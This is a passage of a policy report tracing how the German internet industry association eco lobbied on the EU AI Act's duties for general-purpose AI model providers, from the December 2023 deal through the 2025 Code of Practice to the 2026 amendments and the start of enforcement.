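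The other objection, made by Bareis, is that the scheme would shift the costs of compliance and liability from a few model developers to the thousands of companies and public agencies that use their models. The German AI Association had much the same worry about liability, even though it also represents developers, so the objection is harder to dismiss as hostility to the industry.

Bitkom's *Europa vor entscheidender Weichenstellung bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023) answered some of this criticism on 5 December, the day before the last round of talks began. Wintergerst said that mandatory self-regulation would still involve rules, since companies, researchers and civil society would together write standards that could be very specific about documentation and safety. He argued that fixed rules in the Act would soon be out of date, and that developers could not assess the risks of uses they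 did not foresee.

The point about unforeseen uses is a fair objection to requiring developers to assess every risk, but not to requiring them to be transparent. A developer can publish the results of its bias tests without knowing that a customer will use the model to rank job applicants. Bitkom also did not explain what would make an unwilling developer follow the standards.

Meyer reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, objected that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which was "exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". If the contents are the same, self-regulation needs some other advantage, most plausibly the speed that eco had stressed in September, since experts can revise a code in months. That is a good reason to put the details of a model card in a code, but the law could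 still require the card to be published, as the Commission's compromise did.

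## How did eco judge the December 2023 deal, and what became of its requests?

eco was disappointed with the deal. It thought the negotiators had been too strict on foundation models and too lax on biometric surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places. The final Act nevertheless gave eco several of the things it had asked for earlier in the year. It did not get its way on two important points: all developers have binding duties, and developers of the most capable models have more of them.

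### Süme's statement of 12 December

Four days after the deal, eco (2023) published a one-paragraph comment by its chair, Oliver Süme. He said the EU had wanted to be a pioneer but did not seem to have helped itself as a location for digital and AI companies. He particularly regretted that Germany, France and Italy had lost to Parliament with their code-of-conduct approach to foundation models and generative AI. He did not say which part of that approach eco valued most, for example the compulsory model cards or the initial lack of sanctions.

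Süme also criticised the decision not to completely ban real-time biometric identification in public spaces. Police use this technology, for instance, to compare faces in live camera footage with a list of wanted people. Süme expected the decision to further reduce public trust in AI.

The negotiators had in fact agreed on a ban with exceptions. According to *EU reaches deal on AI Act* (2023), a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, police could use the technology only in connection with 16 listed crimes, to find missing victims of certain crimes, or to prevent terrorist attacks. A judge or an independent administrative authority would normally have to approve it first. This was close to eco's fallback position. In its July paper, eco called for a complete ban in the conclusion but wrote in the main text that biometric recognition should be used in public "if at all, in individual cases" and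 with a judge's approval.

Süme called the whole deal a missed opportunity for an innovative AI ecosystem in Europe and warned against repeating the mistakes of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when putting the Act into practice. He did not name those mistakes, but he probably meant that national authorities interpret the GDPR differently, since he then asked for a level playing field in Europe.

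### How other associations reacted

Bitkom (2023) was harsher about the rules for models. On 9 December its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, called the deal a political success for show, at the expense of business and society. He objected that the Act would regulate general-purpose AI models as a technology, regardless of how they were used. Like Süme, he cited the GDPR as a warning.

DigitalEurope's *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023) made the same objection about regulating technology. It also cited an estimate that compliance would cost a 50-person company around €300,000. That figure comes from a study for the Commission's original impact assessment, which accompanied a proposal with no rules for foundation models, so it is not evidence of what those rules cost.

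The German AI Association was more positive in its statement of 10 December, *EU AI Act* (2023). It welcomed the deal as a step towards legal certainty and found it lighter in some respects than Parliament's position. It still doubted that computing power was a good measure of risk, because developers were moving towards smaller models that need less hardware. It also wanted to see the exact rules on what developers must tell the companies that build on their models.

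eco was the only one of the four to criticise the exceptions for biometric identification. On foundation models it was closest to Bitkom.

### What the negotiators agreed, and what became law

No consolidated text existed when these associations commented, so Bird & Bird had to rely on reports of the deal, some of them contradictory. According to its summary, all providers of general-purpose AI models would have to document their models, inform the companies that build on them and comply with copyright law. Providers of models with systemic risk would have further duties. The firm noted that the systemic-risk threshold covered only the largest models, such as GPT-4, and so favoured smaller European ones from companies such as Aleph Alpha and Mistral.

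The final Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It has the same two levels. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

- write technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the text and data mining opt-out;
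- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the models, including by trying to make them fail; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against cyberattacks.

Article 51 links systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities". It presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters would therefore stay below the threshold if trained on five trillion tokens (about 6 × 10²⁴ operations) but exceed it with ten trillion (about 1.2 × 10²⁵).

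A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of business users. This partly addresses the complaint in the November statement that the proposed criteria were not clearly linked to risk.

The maximum fine for a model provider under Article 101 is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, that means up to €60 million.

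The Act differs from the reported deal in some details. Bird & Bird understood that only providers of models with systemic risk could use codes of practice to show compliance, but the Act gives all providers this option. The firm also expected the Act to exempt open-source models entirely unless they posed a systemic risk. The final exemption covers the documentation duties but not the copyright policy or the summary of training content.

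### eco's requests and the final Act

The table compares eco's main requests of 2023 with the Act. It includes the request for codes in place of binding duties, although eco backed that only after the deal.

| eco's position in 2023 | What the Act provides | Article | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No general high-risk label for foundation models (July) | Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use; models have separate duties | 6, 53 | Met |
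| No full disclosure of training data (July) | A public summary of training content | 53(1)(d) | Partly met |
| Keep the text and data mining opt-out (July) | Providers need a policy for respecting it | 53(1)(c) | Met |
| Complete ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces (July) | Ban on real-time identification for law enforcement, with exceptions | 5(1)(h) | Partly met |
| Codes that industry helps to write and the EU recognises (September) | Codes of practice, which the Commission can approve | 56 | Met |
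| No duties tied to a model's capability without a clear link to risk (November) | Further duties for models with high-impact capabilities | 51, 55 | Refused |
| Information about models for the companies that deploy them (November) | Providers must inform companies that build a model into their systems | 53(1)(b) | Met |
| Codes in place of binding duties (supported on 12 December) | Binding duties and fines; a code is one way to show compliance | 53, 55, 101 | Refused |

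The high-risk request was easy to meet, since Parliament had not proposed the label either. On training data, eco avoided full disclosure but had also opposed the milder duty that Parliament proposed. The Commission has since published a template for the summary, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reported. Under the template, developers list the largest 10 per cent of the domain names they scraped, measured by amount of content, with a lower requirement for small companies. This is much less than a list of every work but more than a general description.

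The information duty helps the recruitment company in the running example, which builds software to rank applicants. If a developer knows that its language model associates engineers with men, it arguably must disclose this to the company as a limitation. An employer that only buys the finished software has no claim on the model's developer under Article 53 and depends on the recruitment company's instructions.

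### Did the code-of-conduct approach fail?

Süme was right that the three governments lost on the legal question, since the Act has tiers, fines and binding duties.

But codes of practice still matter under the Act. Articles 53 and 55 describe each duty in a few lines, and a code can explain what a provider should do to meet it. Until the EU has harmonised standards, a provider can show that it meets its duties by following the code. The Act also keeps the substance of the governments' proposed model card, as documentation that a provider must prepare.

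Bitkom recognised some of this in December 2023. Rohleder described codes of practice as a proven form of mandatory self-regulation and complained only that they would cover a small part of the requirements, while the law would rigidly fix the rest. He underestimated their scope, because Article 56 requires codes to cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which is nearly everything the Act requires of model providers.

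The AI Act even has a partial equivalent of the joint paper's observation period. The duties for new models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Unlike the period the three governments proposed, this one had a fixed end, and developers had legal duties during it.

Although the approach thus did not replace legislation, much of it survived as a way of applying the law. This is fairly close to what eco had requested in September 2023.

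### eco and the Code of Practice

eco soon turned to making use of the codes. On 13 March 2024, the day of Parliament's final vote on the Act, eco (2024) said that setting up the AI Office and promoting codes of practice "must now take priority". The AI Office is the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models. Süme also warned that separate national approaches would produce a patchwork of rules, which makes his earlier remark about the GDPR clearer.

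Independent experts then drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with input from more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and rights holders, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). eco commented on the third draft in its *Position Paper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2025), dated 28 March. This seven-page paper is eco's most detailed statement on rules for model developers and is much more specific than anything it published in 2023.

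eco thought that the code could be a valuable instrument, provided that it added nothing to the Act. It gave two reasons. The Act was already demanding, and it represented a balance of interests that legislators had agreed democratically, so any further requirement should go through the legislative process.

Eco liked the draft's model card, a form with word limits that showed companies, especially small ones, what to provide. But it found the questions about training data and system architecture too detailed and feared that answering them could expose trade secrets. It also objected to keeping the information for ten years after a model is shut down, and pointed out that providers find it hard to measure the energy a model consumes in use.

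On safety, eco welcomed the draft's narrower focus on high-impact capabilities. Its main objection was to compulsory testing by outside experts, who would need extensive access to a model. eco argued that this endangered trade secrets and the model's security, and that developers already had the necessary expertise. It also argued that a recital of the Act offered outside testing only as an option. The argument about expertise is weaker than the legal one, because a developer may know its model best but also has a commercial reason to overlook a problem that would delay a release.

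eco further argued that developers cannot prevent manipulation of users at the level of the model, because they cannot foresee every use. It wanted the code to place such duties on AI systems where possible. In the copyright chapter, it defended the opt-out through robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated crawlers what they may collect. It opposed a duty to limit the memorisation of training content, since the Act does not mention one.

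The position on fine-tuning mattered most to companies that build on other people's models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on smaller and more specialised data. If the recruitment company fine-tuned a language model on old job applications, it might become the provider of a general-purpose AI model. eco asked that fine-tuning not normally make a company the provider. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 largely solved the problem. As a rule, a company becomes the provider only if modifying the model takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

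eco sent a seven-page paper to the Bundestag's members, groups and committees on 28 March, according to the Lobbyregister's *Umsetzung der EU KI-Verordnung (AI Act)* (2024), its entry on the Act in the German lobby register. The date and length match the paper on the code. The entry names no federal ministry as a recipient. It does not cover lobbying in Brussels, where the AI Office was organising the drafting.

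Two months later, eco's *The Future of AI in Europe* (2025) backed an appeal by a group of European associations, including EuroISPA, to simplify the draft considerably. The appeal again criticised compulsory outside audits and extensive documentation.

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Bitkom (2025) found it simpler than the early drafts and closer to the text of the Act, but still wanted changes to testing duties it considered vague. eco had only limited success with its own objections. The code still provides for outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, with some exceptions, and for safeguards against output that infringes copyright by reproducing training content.

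eco does not appear to have published a position on the final code. On 31 July 2025, three weeks after its release and two days before the duties for models began to apply, eco (2025) complained that the Act mainly created legal uncertainty and called for an open discussion about suspending individual requirements. It mentioned neither the code nor general-purpose AI models. In an eco survey, 41 per cent of IT decision-makers called the unclear legal situation the biggest obstacle to using AI, but 40 per cent named security concerns, so the law hardly stood out.

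eco's members were divided over the code, which may be one reason for its silence. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM signed in the summer of 2025, while Meta refused. Signing has practical advantages. Euronews (2025) reported that, according to the Commission, companies that did not sign could expect more scrutiny.

In a list of core demands from 2 September 2025, eco (2025) asked the EU to assess the Act's effects before passing more AI laws. It also wanted technical standards to be ready before the provisions that depend on them began to apply.

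### The request for a delay in 2026

By early 2026 the EU was negotiating the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The Commission had proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. In its *Position Paper on the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), dated 2 March, eco asked for transitional periods of up to 24 months that would also cover general-purpose AI models.

eco argued that many models are used both on their own and as components of high-risk systems, so different timetables would create legal uncertainty and discourage investment. There is something to this, because a recruitment company needs to know what its supplier will provide. But the duties for new models had already applied for seven months. A delay would have suspended rules that developers were supposed to be following, and the recruitment company would have lost its legal claim to information it needed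 in order to prepare.

eco did not press the point consistently in its public statements. On 23 March, eco's *AI Omnibus Must Be the Starting Point for Genuine Relief* (2026) called for long and uniform transition periods for all AI *systems* and did not mention models. A month later eco wrote to the German chancellor and the digital minister together with BVDW, an association of digital businesses. BVDW and eco's *Jetzt handeln, um KI-Anwendung in Deutschland zu stärken!* (2026) asked for twelve more months to comply with the labelling rules for generative AI. The letter also asked that a planned ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images should not make model developers liable for misuse by others. It did not ask for a delay to the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

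eco's statements on Germany's implementing law say nothing about these duties either. On 12 February, eco (2026) welcomed the plan to make the Federal Network Agency the central German authority for the Act but warned of conflicting interpretations. On 12 June, when the Bundestag passed the law, eco (2026) repeated that the agency's coordination centre had no power to issue instructions. The omission makes sense, since the AI Office and not a German authority supervises general-purpose AI models.

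The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. They did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose AI models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), so eco did not get the delay it had requested in March. Providers of generative systems already on the market got four months to add machine-readable marks, according to Gao's article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). eco and BVDW had wanted twelve months, for new systems as well.

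eco did get a stronger AI Office, which it had welcomed in March. The Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. Companies that build on a model can report its developer through a dedicated channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

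Most high-risk systems, including recruitment software, do not have to meet the requirements for such systems until 2 December 2027. The EU is therefore enforcing model developers' duties before those of the companies that use the models for high-risk purposes, although eco had argued since 2020 that the risk depends on how AI is used.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes that the Office expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.
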